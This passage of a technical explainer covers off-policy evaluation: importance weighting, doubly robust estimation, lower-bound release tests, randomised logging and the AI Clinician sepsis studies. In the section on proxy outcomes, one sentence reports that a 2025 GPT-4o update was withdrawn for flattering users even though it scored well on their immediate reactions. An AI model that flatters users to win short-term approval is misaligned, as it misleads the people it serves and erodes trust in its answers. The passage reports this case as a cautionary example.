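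Agarwal, Basu and colleagues (2017), in *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers*, prove that this gives the right answer on average. The expected value of one weighted outcome is

$$\sum_x \Pr(x) \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid x)\, \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}\, \bar r(x,a) = \sum_x \Pr(x) \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, \bar r(x,a) = V(\pi),$$

because $\pi_0$ cancels.

Take the candidate "always give a voucher". Every apology gets weight 0. An angry customer's voucher had propensity 0.8 and gets weight 1/0.8 = 1.25. A calm customer's voucher had propensity 0.1 and gets weight 10, so each of those 60 customers stands in for ten calm customers. The estimate is

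$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}} = \frac{160/0.8 + 54/0.1}{1000} = \frac{200 + 540}{1000} = 0.74,$$

compared with 0.678 for the policy in service. The projected gain is 6.2 points, although the raw averages suggested a large loss.

The proof depends on several conditions:

- The log needs support: $\pi_0$ must give a non-zero propensity to every action that the candidate would take. Otherwise there is nothing to cancel.
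- The propensities must be correct, and nothing outside the log may have influenced both the action and the outcome. If supervisors sometimes stepped in to give vouchers to customers who sounded upset on the phone, and nobody recorded it, the confounding returns.
- One customer's outcome must not depend on what another received. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, consider this reasonable for a home page with a single recommendation slot, but not necessarily for feeds with several slots or for social platforms.
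- Future customers must resemble those in the log.

When the system itself picks actions at random with known probabilities, the second condition holds by design, as Douglas and colleagues point out, but the other conditions can still fail.

### How much evidence the weights leave

Only the 380 voucher records contribute to the estimate, and 60 of them carry 60% of the weight. The effective sample size expresses this loss of information:

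$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{320 \times 1.25^2 + 60 \times 10^2} = \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{6{,}500} \approx 154.$$

For judging this candidate, the 1,000 logged complaints are worth roughly 154 complaints from a live trial of it.

The confidence interval is correspondingly wide. The 1,000 weighted outcomes have a standard deviation of 2.26, so the standard error is $2.26/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.071$ and the 95% interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.88. Part of this width comes from chance variation in how many calm customers received vouchers. If the agent had given vouchers to 70 of them and resolved 63 of those complaints, the success rate would still be 90%, but the IPS estimate would rise to 0.83.

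Self-normalised weighting reduces this problem by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of records:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

In the case with 70 vouchers, this gives 830/1100, or about 0.75. In the original log, the weights happen to add up to exactly 1,000, so the estimate is still 0.74, but its 95% interval is narrower, from about 0.68 to 0.80. This method adds a small bias, which shrinks as the log grows.

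An approver would compare these intervals with the current policy's 0.678. The plain interval contains that value, so by that method the voucher policy could be better or worse. The self-normalised interval narrowly excludes it. But 0.678 is also an estimate from the same records, so the interval for the gain is more useful. That interval runs from about 1 to 11 points with self-normalisation and from −7 to 20 points without it. The operator should choose the method before seeing the results, or staff could report whichever interval supports their proposal.

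The approver may conclude that vouchers probably help, but the size of the gain is uncertain and most of the evidence comes from 60 calm customers. If the vouchers had satisfied six fewer of them, the estimate would have been 0.68 and the gain would have almost disappeared. The candidate policy would also hand out 620 more vouchers per 1,000 complaints to resolve 62 more, or ten vouchers for each extra resolution, and the outcome measure excludes their cost. The evidence justifies a small live trial, but hardly a full release.

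### Replay, outcome models and the doubly robust estimator

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, describe a replay method that needs no weights. It assumes that the policy in service chose among $K$ actions uniformly at random. The evaluator runs the candidate on each recorded situation, keeps the record if the candidate picks the logged action, and discards it otherwise. The estimate is the average outcome of the kept records:

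$$\hat V_{\text{replay}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} r_i, \qquad M = \{\, i : \pi(x_i) = a_i \,\}.$$

The method keeps only one record in $K$ on average, so with 20 articles to choose from, getting 1,000 usable records takes a log of about 20,000. But it can also evaluate a candidate that keeps learning after release, because any given history is as likely to arise from the kept records as from live use.

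Plain replay of the voucher log would keep all 380 vouchers and give 56.3%, which is misleading because the agent did not choose uniformly. Li and colleagues note that rejection sampling can fix this but needs more data. Here the evaluator would keep all 60 calm customers with vouchers but only a random one in eight of the angry ones, about 40. On average, 74 of those 100 complaints were resolved, which again gives 0.74 but uses only a tenth of the log.

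Discarding records also means that a candidate that learns gets less data in a given period than it would in deployment. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) gives the example of news articles, which stay active for between a few hours and two days. Under replay, a learning algorithm receives only a fraction of the clicks on each article before it disappears, and a longer log does not help because it only adds different articles. A candidate that does not learn between releases does not have this problem.

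The direct method uses every record. The operator fits a model $\hat q(x,a)$ that predicts the outcome of any action in any situation, and then averages its predictions for the actions the candidate would take:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a).$$

This method needs no propensities, and its estimates vary little from one log to another, but they are only as accurate as the model. If the voucher model includes mood, it predicts 0.5 for angry customers and 0.9 for calm ones, and the method returns $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.74$. If the model leaves mood out, it predicts 0.563 for everyone, and a larger log would make that wrong estimate more precise without correcting it.

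Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combine the two approaches. The doubly robust estimator starts with the model's prediction and uses the weighted records to correct its errors:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \hat V_{\text{DM}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big(r_i - \hat q(x_i,a_i)\big).$$

Its bias is the average product of the error in the outcome model and the relative error in the propensities, so it vanishes if either one is right. The voucher log shows this if the operator leaves mood out of the outcome model, out of the propensities (using 0.38, the overall share of vouchers, for everyone), or out of both:

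| Where the operator leaves out mood | IPS | Direct method | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Outcome model | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Propensities | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The doubly robust estimator can also be more precise than IPS. Dudík and colleagues split the variance of IPS into three parts. For the voucher candidate, noise in the outcomes contributes 0.67, differences between customers 0.04, and a penalty for uneven weights 4.40. In the doubly robust version, that penalty depends on the size of the model's errors instead of the size of the outcomes. With an accurate model, the penalty nearly disappears and the 95% interval narrows to about 0.69 to 0.79. In classification datasets where they knew the true answer, Dudík and colleagues found that both estimators were unbiased and the doubly robust one had the smaller error.

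Some tools discourage relying on the direct method alone. In *Offline Policy Evaluation Using the Command Line*, a tutorial for the open-source learning program Vowpal Wabbit, maxpagels explains that the production policy's log contains mostly good actions, so a model fitted to it is trained on few bad ones. One of the program's older evaluation modes returns an error if the user selects the direct method.

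Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, show how the methods can disagree on real tutoring logs. The tutors had not recorded propensities, so Girard and colleagues estimated them from the exercises that pupils received. They scored a solved exercise by its difficulty and an unsolved one as zero. One of their candidates gave each pupil the difficulty that a standard model of ability (the Rasch model) predicted would score best. The table compares it with the existing policy on two logs from ASSISTments, an online tutoring platform:

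| Log and policy | Self-normalised | Doubly robust | Direct method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, existing policy | 0.882 | 0.877 | 0.883 |
| 2015, model's preferred difficulty | 1.083 | 1.114 | 1.170 |
| 2009, existing policy | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.651 |
| 2009, model's preferred difficulty | 0.537 | 0.623 | 0.787 |

On the 2015 log, all three methods project a clear gain. On the 2009 log, the direct method projects a gain of 21%, while the other two project a loss. The direct method was bound to score this candidate highly, because the same model was used to design the policy and to score it. That model also fitted the 2009 log worse than the other three logs that Girard and colleagues studied. They treat agreement between estimators as a sign of reliability, which is sensible as long as the estimators don't share a flaw. If they all rely on a log that omits mood, for example, they can agree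 on the wrong answer.

### Repeated releases and repeated decisions

An operator that releases changes regularly will have logs from several versions of its policy. It can combine them by weighting each record by the propensity under the version that produced it, but a few huge weights from a version very unlike the candidate can dominate the estimate. Agarwal and colleagues give an example with one record from each of two policies, where discarding the record from the policy less similar to the candidate cuts the variance of the estimate from 64.27 to 4.27.

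Their balanced estimator makes better use of the data. It replaces the denominator of every weight with the average propensity across versions,

$$\pi_{\text{avg}}(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k\, \pi_k(a \mid x),$$

where version $k$ produced $n_k$ of the $n$ records. Agarwal and colleagues prove that its variance is never higher than that of the obvious approach. It also needs only one of the versions to have tried each action the candidate would take. The operator has to keep the old versions, because it must be able to compute what each of them would have done in situations that another version handled. *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) also lists a doubly robust form of this estimator.

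Long interactions cause more trouble. If an agent makes $T$ decisions in a conversation and the outcome arrives at the end, the conversation's weight is the product of the weights for each decision:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid h_t)},$$

where $h_t$ is the history up to that point. The product is necessary because an early action changes the situations that follow, so the whole sequence has to be one the candidate could have produced. Suppose the candidate always takes an action to which the current policy gives propensity 0.5. With one such decision, half the conversations match. With ten, about one in 1,024 matches, and it gets a weight of 1,024.

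Lee et al. (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, report a severe case. They evaluated a language-model policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, on the records of 500 patients. Even after they capped the weights of individual decisions, which affected 47% of them, the effective sample size was 1.9 and a single patient carried about two thirds of the total weight. Lee et al. note that this sample size does not apply to fitted Q evaluation, a multi-step relative of the direct method that avoids multiplying weights but depends on its outcome model being right.

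Narrow changes are much easier to evaluate. If a candidate differs from the current policy at only one decision in a conversation, every other ratio equals 1 and the product is a single weight. An operator who wants usable estimates therefore has a reason to propose one change at a time.

### Policies that always pick the same action

If the agent had never given calm customers a voucher, the log would contain no evidence of what a voucher does for their complaints, which make up 60% of the total. With the results for angry customers unchanged, the share of complaints resolved under "always give a voucher" could be anywhere from 0.20, if none of the calm customers' complaints were resolved, to 0.80, if all of them were.

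The estimators would still return a number. IPS would give 0.20, because it counts the missing cases as failures. The self-normalised version would give 0.50, because it treats calm customers like angry ones. The direct method would return its model's extrapolation from angry customers to calm ones. No warning would appear with any of these figures unless someone had programmed a check for support.

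Many deployed systems are in this position. The tutor's original rule, "move up after three correct answers", never moves a pupil up after two. On Pix, a platform that teaches digital skills, every student received the same first exercise, and Girard and colleagues excluded that round from their analysis. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) describes the same difficulty in advertising auctions, where the highest bidder always wins, so the log has no record of how users would have responded to the other ads. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) finds that existing estimators become severely biased when the logged rankings involve no randomness. Both papers look for ways to evaluate candidate policies without randomness in the logs. Any such method has to replace the missing records with an assumption, for example that users respond similarly to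 similar items, and the approver must judge whether that assumption is reasonable.

### Requiring the lower bound to win

An operator can decide in advance how strong the offline evidence must be. A common rule is to propose a change only if the lower end of the confidence interval for the new policy's estimated performance is above the current policy's performance. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh developed this approach in two 2015 papers, one on calculating the bound and one on using it to improve a policy. Later work uses the term "safe policy improvement" for the goal of finding a policy that is better than the existing one with high probability.

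One of their bounds, which *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) also uses, relies on the empirical Bernstein inequality. For $n$ weighted outcomes between 0 and $b$, with sample variance $\hat\sigma^2$, the true value exceeds

$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}} - \sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7\,b\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For the voucher candidate, $b = 10$ and $\hat\sigma^2 \approx 5.1$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is $0.74 - 0.19 - 0.09 = 0.46$, far below 0.678. The log would need about 12,500 complaints in the same proportions before the bound passed the current policy's rate, even if the operator knew that rate exactly.

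The bound is so cautious because it holds for any distribution of outcomes within the range. Approximate bounds need less data. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) obtains them by repeatedly resampling the log and recording how much the estimate varies. A still simpler option is the normal approximation, which *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) applies directly to the gain over the current policy:

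$$\text{lower bound} = \hat V(\pi) - \hat V(\pi_0) - z_{1-\delta/L} \times \text{standard error of the gain}.$$

Here $z$ is a quantile of the normal distribution, and the operator divides the permitted error $\delta$ among $L$ comparisons. With self-normalised weights, the voucher candidate has a gain of 0.062 and a standard error of 0.026. If it is the only candidate, $z = 1.645$, the bound is about +0.02 and it passes. If it is the best of ten candidates that staff tried on the same log, $z = 2.576$, the bound is about −0.005 and it fails. Staff therefore need to record every candidate they test, including those they drop, because the best of many will look good partly by luck.

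*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies this idea to a language model setting. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes $N$ answers and a scoring model picks one. The method adopts a larger $N$ only if a lower bound that holds for all the options at once shows an improvement over $N = 1$. The paper's guarantee of no harm is asymptotic, meaning it holds as the log becomes large. *InvEvolve* (2026) uses a similar rule for stock-ordering policies that a language model writes, and keeps the reference policy if no candidate's lower bound clears the threshold. *Hi-CoLA* (2026) trains a control policy for flexible bus routes to maximise the lower bound itself, then uses the bound to decide whether to deploy it.

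The data used to compute the bound must be separate from the data that produced the candidate. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) therefore splits the log, learning the policy from one part and computing the bound on the other. If staff noticed the benefit of vouchers in these 1,000 complaints, they should test the idea on the next 1,000.

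A lower-bound test accepts or rejects a whole candidate. Another approach limits the candidate to situations where the log holds enough evidence. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one such algorithm, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, which changes the existing behaviour only for combinations of situation and action that appear at least a set number of times. With a threshold of 70 records, the voucher agent would give every angry customer a voucher but keep its current behaviour with calm customers, because only 60 of them got one. The projected rate would be 0.686, which gives up most of the possible gain but avoids the part of the change with the least evidence.

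These tests limit how often a worse policy passes by chance. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the method in *Policy Learning with Abstention* kept that rate at or below 5%. The tests don't protect against wrong propensities, a missing confounder or a change in customers after release, because the interval measures only sampling error. They also reject many good changes when the log is small, which is tolerable for an operator that can collect more evidence cheaply.

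### Buying evidence with randomisation

The way to collect that evidence is to add a little randomness to the policy in service. Return to the tutor, which moves a random share of pupils up after two correct answers instead of three. Suppose 10,000 pupils reach that point, about 70% of those who move up early succeed later, and, unknown to the staff, moving up early lowers a pupil's chance of success by 10 percentage points. These invented figures show what each level of randomisation buys and what it costs:

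| Share moved up early | Pupils who provide evidence | 95% margin on their success rate | Expected extra failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | ±9 points | 10 |
| 5% | 500 | ±4 points | 50 |
| 20% | 2,000 | ±2 points | 200 |

Halving the margin of error takes roughly four times as many pupils and does four times as much harm if the new action is worse. If it is better, randomisation helps some pupils, but the staff can't know that in advance. They can limit the harm by randomising at a low rate for longer, as long as pupils and exercises don't change much in the meantime.

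*Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (Kong, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix collects logs for evaluating untried policies. The company selects the artwork and video previews that each member sees for a title. Its production policy shows some images far more often than others, so an evaluation on ordinary logs underestimates any new model that would choose differently. Netflix therefore picks among the candidate images at random for a small fraction of traffic, and records the exact probability of each choice. It can then reuse these records to compare many new models before running a live test. Some members see artwork that suits them less well as a result, which is among the mildest harms randomisation can cause.

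Uniform randomisation is inefficient when there are many actions. Douglas and colleagues simulated a recommender with 10,000 items and a candidate policy that would choose among the ten best. When logging concentrated on the ten items with the highest estimated appeal, 1,000 records gave as accurate an evaluation as 100,000 records from uniform logging, and users got better recommendations during logging. Uniform logging is the safest choice only when the operator knows nothing about the items or the candidate policies it will later want to test.

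If the operator knows both the candidate $\pi$ and the success probability $\mu(a,x)$ of each action, Douglas and colleagues show that the most informative logging policy for IPS is

$$\pi_0^*(a \mid x) \propto \pi(a \mid x)\sqrt{\mu(a,x)}.$$

Suppose one item succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%, and the candidate policy would show the better item only 10% of the time. The best logging policy shows it 25% of the time, which gives a more precise estimate of the candidate than running the candidate itself, and produces more successes along the way. Calculating that share requires the success probabilities, and an operator who already knew them would hardly need an evaluation. In practice the operator has rough estimates, and Douglas and colleagues suggest favouring the items that currently look best while leaving some probability for the others. If the candidate always takes the same action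 in a given situation, as "always give a voucher" does, the best logging policy is the candidate itself.

Past A/B tests, which assign users at random to two or more versions, are another source of randomised records that the operator may already have. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (Alves, Laurentino and colleagues, 2026), from the research institute of the Brazilian bank Itaú, uses such records to decide whether a personalised policy is worth trying. In the paper's simulations, the doubly robust estimator distinguished personalised policies from fixed ones when customers responded differently from one another, and found little benefit from personalisation when they did not. The researchers use it to screen candidates and do not expect it to predict exactly how policies that keep learning will rank in service.

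Changes can still be held for approval when a policy randomises. A policy that moves 5% of pupils up early is still frozen, because its probabilities stay the same until someone approves a new version. Approvers should see what share of decisions is random and which actions are covered, since some customers will receive an action that the system does not rate as best for them. For the voucher agent, raising the share of calm customers who get a voucher from 10% to 30% would mean 120 more vouchers per 1,000 complaints, or €600 at an invented price of €5 each, and would raise the effective sample size for "always give a voucher" from 154 to 400.

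Some actions are too harmful or expensive to take at random, such as issuing large refunds or giving a pupil material that a teacher has ruled out. The log can't be used to evaluate a candidate policy that takes those actions, however long the system runs, so evidence about them has to come from somewhere else.

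## What makes an offline estimate wrong?

An offline estimate can be wrong because the log is small, or because the log, the outcome measure or the future differs from what the estimator assumes. The confidence interval accounts only for error from the log's limited size.

### Too few records of what the candidate would do

The best-documented case is the AI Clinician, a program that Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues introduced in 2018 to recommend treatment for intensive-care patients with sepsis. These patients receive intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the best doses are uncertain. The program learned a dosing policy from about 17,000 intensive-care admissions and recommends one of 25 dose combinations every four hours. Its scoring assigns +100 to a survivor and −100 to a death. On records from 128 other hospitals, its policy had an estimated value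 of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' actual treatment. Imperial College London announced in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* that the program had matched or beaten the doctors' decisions 98% of the time.

Nobody had yet treated a patient on the program's advice. Earlier that year, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) had examined how much evidence supports an estimate of this kind in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. The group, which included three of the AI Clinician's developers, used a similar method to learn a different policy from the published one and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of them had received the recommended doses at every step, so only those 25 counted towards the estimate. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging about 15 hours compared with 52 hours for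 all the patients. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

With so few matches, the estimates became implausible. Under one weighted estimator, the best policy was never to give either treatment, because the only patients who matched it were those whom doctors had left untreated, and they were the healthiest. An estimate from a fitted model varied less but was far too optimistic. On its scale, the doctors scored about 30, and a score of 50 meant that nobody died. The learned policy scored about 70, which would require that nobody died and that the average stay fell by more than half. *Medical world models* (2026) similarly warns that learned simulators can amplify the bias in clinical records.

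Better outcomes where past decisions matched the candidate's are also unreliable evidence that the candidate is better. The AI Clinician's developers reported that patients died least often when doctors' doses matched its recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same chart for their own policy, for random doses and for no treatment. All three charts showed the fewest deaths where the doses matched, and for vasopressors the charts were indistinguishable. Sicker patients get much larger doses, so under almost any policy the patients whose doses are furthest from the recommendation are the sickest.

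In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) criticised the AI Clinician, partly because a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the program was a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" as a medical device. They agreed that the no-drug estimate covers only the healthiest patients, but argued that their policy does not benefit in the same way, because it gives vasopressors more often than doctors do. They had also limited the program to treatments that doctors gave fairly often. In 513 of its 750 patient states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time.

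That is reasonable support for one decision, but not for a whole stay. Even if doctors agreed with the program half the time, 13 agreements in a row would happen for only about one patient in 8,192. Komorowski and colleagues' model also reproduced the doctors' results, with a simulated death rate of 22.47% against an actual 22.5%. This check is useful, but it tests the model on the doctors' policy, whose results were already known.

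In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on learned treatment policies. Random policies beat the learned ones in some experiments, depending on the evaluation method and the definition of success. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* is a protocol for a study in four intensive-care units. The study is observational and is meant to confirm that the software works reliably, so it can't show whether following the software's advice saves lives.

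The usual remedy is to look at the weights before the estimate and reject any candidate that too few records support. Gottesman and colleagues also recommend staying close to existing practice, or suggesting several acceptable actions instead of one, so that more records match. These precautions limit the operator to changes that resemble what the system already does.

### Picking the best of many candidates

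Suppose staff test 20 prompt edits on a log. None of the edits has any effect, and each estimate has a standard error of 3 percentage points. Chance alone will make some edits look good and others bad, and staff will naturally put forward the best. For $L$ independent estimates with standard error $s$, the winner's expected gain is

$$s \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, L\, \phi(z)\, \Phi(z)^{L-1}\, dz,$$

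where $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ is the probability of a value below $z$. For 20 candidates the integral is 1.87, so the best edit will look about 5.6 points better than the current prompt. The illusion grows with the number of candidates:

| Useless candidates tested | Average apparent gain of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 5 | 3.5 points |
| 20 | 5.6 points |
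| 100 | 7.5 points |
| 500 | 9.1 points |

Estimates from the same log usually rise and fall together, which reduces the overestimate that comes from picking the best one. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the best of 20 would look about 4 points better. A stricter lower-bound test keeps out most useless edits but doesn't correct the winner's projected gain, so approvers will still see a figure that is too high.

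The remedy, as described earlier, is to test the winner on a holdout of records that played no part in choosing it. In the example, the winner's estimate on those records would correctly average zero. But splitting the log in half raises the standard error from 3 points to about 4.2, so the margin of error is roughly ±8 points. The holdout also becomes less reliable if staff return to it after each disappointing result to try another candidate, because it is then part of the search.

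Shrinkage uses the whole log and pulls each estimate towards the average effect of similar changes. If true effects vary around an average $m$ with standard deviation $\tau$, the corrected estimate is

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\,(\text{estimate} - m).$$

Suppose the effects of the operator's past changes had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The fraction is then $2.25/(2.25+9) = 0.2$, and the winner's 5.6 points shrink to 1.1. The operator can estimate $\tau$ from its record of past releases, or from the spread of the current estimates, whose variance should be about $\tau^2 + s^2$. If 20 estimates vary by no more than the standard error would produce, $\tau$ is close to zero and so is the corrected gain. But shrinkage also reduces the estimate for a rare change that really is much better, and it has little basis for a change unlike any past release.

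Selection can also happen within a single candidate. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes the argument that a learning program may recommend dangerous treatments for the sickest patients. These patients reliably do poorly on common treatments, while rare treatments can have high estimates based on very little data. A program that picks the treatment with the highest estimate for each kind of patient will therefore tend to pick some whose estimates are high by chance. Alves and colleagues guard against this by fitting their outcome models on one set of records and evaluating policies on another.

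The AI Clinician's developers trained 500 versions and kept the one with the highest lower bound on its estimated performance. Testing that version on other hospitals' records was a sound way to check that it hadn't scored well by luck. But the doctors in those records also gave more treatment to sicker patients, so the test couldn't remove the error this causes.

### Reasons for past actions that nobody recorded

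Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) found in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* that learned policies were biased against aggressive treatment, because the patients who get the most treatment are also the most likely to die. An analyst can adjust for how ill a patient was if that was recorded, but it is harder to adjust for information that doctors used and never wrote down.

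A safety study of the AI Clinician shows how missing context can affect a comparison between a program and doctors. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four hazardous decisions, such as giving no vasopressors and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure. Doctors made that choice in 53.7% of the relevant cases. Across all four hazards, the program chose a hazardous action about 6% less often than doctors did. But the patients whom doctors left untreated were often relatively well in other respects, so the doctors may have decided to tolerate the low pressure. Festor and colleagues selected the data to limit this problem but accepted that missing context may explain some of the decisions, so a small difference like this one could partly reflect what the doctors knew and the data didn't record.

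Similar gaps arise in ordinary products. Suppose teachers can move a pupil up a level by hand and tend to do so for pupils who seem confident in class. The tutor has no record of confidence. Half of the pupils whom teachers move up are confident, compared with 20% of the others. Confident pupils succeed 90% of the time and the rest 60%, whatever level they are on. The pupils who moved up will then succeed 75% of the time and the others 66%, although moving up made no difference. The false gain is

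$$(0.9 - 0.6) \times (0.5 - 0.2) = 0.09,$$

or the effect of the hidden trait multiplied by how unevenly it is spread.

The best remedy is to let the system choose at random with known probabilities, as described earlier. Where people intervene, the operator can ask them to record why. For decisions already in the log, staff can run a sensitivity analysis to estimate how strong a hidden reason would have to be to explain the result. If the tutor's log showed a gain of 12 points, a trait worth 30 points would have to be 40 percentage points more common among the pupils who moved up to account for the whole gain. Staff can't tell from the log whether that is plausible, but a teacher could judge it. Gottesman and colleagues likewise note that no statistical test can establish that medical records contain every relevant reason.

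Analysts can also lose a recorded reason for a treatment when they simplify the data. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patient histories into 100 clusters to make them manageable, then learned a treatment policy from the clusters. When they repeated the grouping from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatments. Such a summary could easily omit information about severity. Learning methods that avoid rarely tried actions don't prevent this. Zhao (2026) points out in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that these methods limit extrapolation but can't recover an effect that the data do not identify.

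### Changes between the log and the release

An estimate describes the period when the system collected the log. Recall that 63% of the questions to the Alibaba sports assistant needed its database during the playoffs, but only 43% in the off-season. Suppose a candidate answers 6 points more of these questions correctly but 5 points fewer of the others. Its overall effect would be

$$0.63 \times 6 - 0.37 \times 5 = +1.9 \text{ points}$$

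in the playoffs and

$$0.43 \times 6 - 0.57 \times 5 = -0.3 \text{ points}$$

in the off-season. An approver who saw only the first figure would release a change that was about to become slightly harmful.

Staff can correct for a change in the mix of situations by reweighting the log to match the expected mix. They can also develop the candidate on older records and test it on newer ones. Zhao recommends such tests because splitting records at random hides changes over time. If the candidate's gain is much smaller in the later months, it will probably shrink further after release. Neither method helps if the same situation starts to produce a different result, for example after a refund rule changes. Reweighting also can't account for kinds of questions that have never appeared in the log.

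A move to a new setting can make an offline estimate less accurate than a change over time would. *Beyond Prediction* (2025) summarises an attempt to apply the AI Clinician in emergency departments. Fewer than 1% of patients there had complete data by the sixth hour, and 49% had received no treatment. The program had learned from intensive-care patients, about whom staff record far more. Even in intensive care, some laboratory results in its records would not have reached doctors in time for the decision, so the offline test gave the program information it would not have in use.

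After release, the candidate's actions can also lead to situations that the old policy rarely produced, where the outcome model may be unreliable. The further the candidate departs from current practice, the more of its effect is untested, which is another reason to propose small changes.

### People and markets that react

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2013), by Léon Bottou and colleagues, analyses how advertisers and users react to the system that places advertisements beside Microsoft's Bing search results. For each search, the system selects advertisements, decides where to put them and charges an advertiser for each click. Analysts can use logs with some randomness to estimate how clicks and revenue would have changed under different placement rules if advertisers had made the same bids. But advertisers revise their bids as their costs change, and users who keep seeing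 irrelevant advertisements learn to ignore them. Both reactions take longer than a single search, so the records of individual searches don't include them.

Bottou and colleagues accounted for advertisers' responses by assuming that each one adjusts its bid until a further change would bring no benefit. This let them estimate where bids would settle after a small change to the system. The method depends on advertisers behaving as assumed and becomes less reliable for large changes. It also needs a separate account of how users respond.

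Interference is a related problem, in which the action taken for one person affects another person's outcome. In Zhao's example, one patient's hospital appointment can delay another's. The same happens when a support agent hands customers over to staff. Suppose 400 customers a day have difficult problems. The current policy hands 200 to staff, who resolve 90% of those cases, and the agent resolves 60% of the rest. A candidate policy would hand over all 400, but staff can handle only 250 promptly, and only 40% of the customers who have to wait get a solution.

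| | Resolved per day |
|---|---|
| Current policy | 300 |
| Candidate, projected from the log | 360 |
| Candidate, in use | 285 |

The estimate applies the 90% success rate to everyone because every handoff in the log went to a team with spare capacity. It would have the same error even with correct propensities and a very large log.

A small live test can miss the effect as well. If 5% of customers get the new policy, the support team receives about 10 extra cases a day and handles them easily. Assigning whole groups to each policy, such as regions with separate support teams, addresses this because customers under the new policy then compete for the same staff. It also makes the estimate less precise, because 12 regions provide only 12 units to compare, however many customers each one has. Groups can still affect each other, for instance if the company moves staff from a quiet region to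 a busy one. Slow reactions, such as customers learning which complaint gets them a refund, may begin only after the test ends.

### Outcomes that stand in for the real goal

Operators often measure what they can observe quickly. A tutoring system can record immediately whether a pupil solved an exercise, but it is meant to help the pupil remember the method next month. Giving everyone easier exercises would raise the number solved and probably reduce learning. An offline estimate could accurately forecast that number and still mislead the approver.

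Komorowski and colleagues cite trials in which better blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels coincided with worse long-term survival. They therefore used survival after 90 days as the AI Clinician's goal. Survival is closer to what patients want, but it provides only one result at the end of a long series of decisions, which left far less usable evidence.

Zhao lists similar problems in health services. A policy that minimises length of stay can send patients home too early, and one that maximises adherence can keep them on a treatment that doesn't help. Most randomised studies in mobile health measure a short-term response, such as activity after a message, so they can miss the fatigue that repeated messages may eventually cause. Consumer products have the same problem. OpenAI withdrew a 2025 update to GPT-4o for flattery, although it had done well on users' immediate reactions.

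An operator can use its past experiments to check whether changes that raised a short-term measure also raised the long-term outcome. A correlation between the two across individuals is not enough, because able pupils solve more exercises and remember more whatever the tutor does. However, few operators have run many long experiments, and a relationship found in past changes may not hold for a new kind of change. If the operator combines several measures into one score, somebody must still choose the weights. Zhao suggests varying those weights and treating the goal as unsettled if small variations produce very different policies.

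### Automated graders that share the system's errors

When a language model decides which conversations failed, its mistakes enter the outcome itself. Let $p$ be the true failure rate, $s$ the share of failures the grader catches and $f$ the share of good conversations it wrongly flags. The reported failure rate is

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

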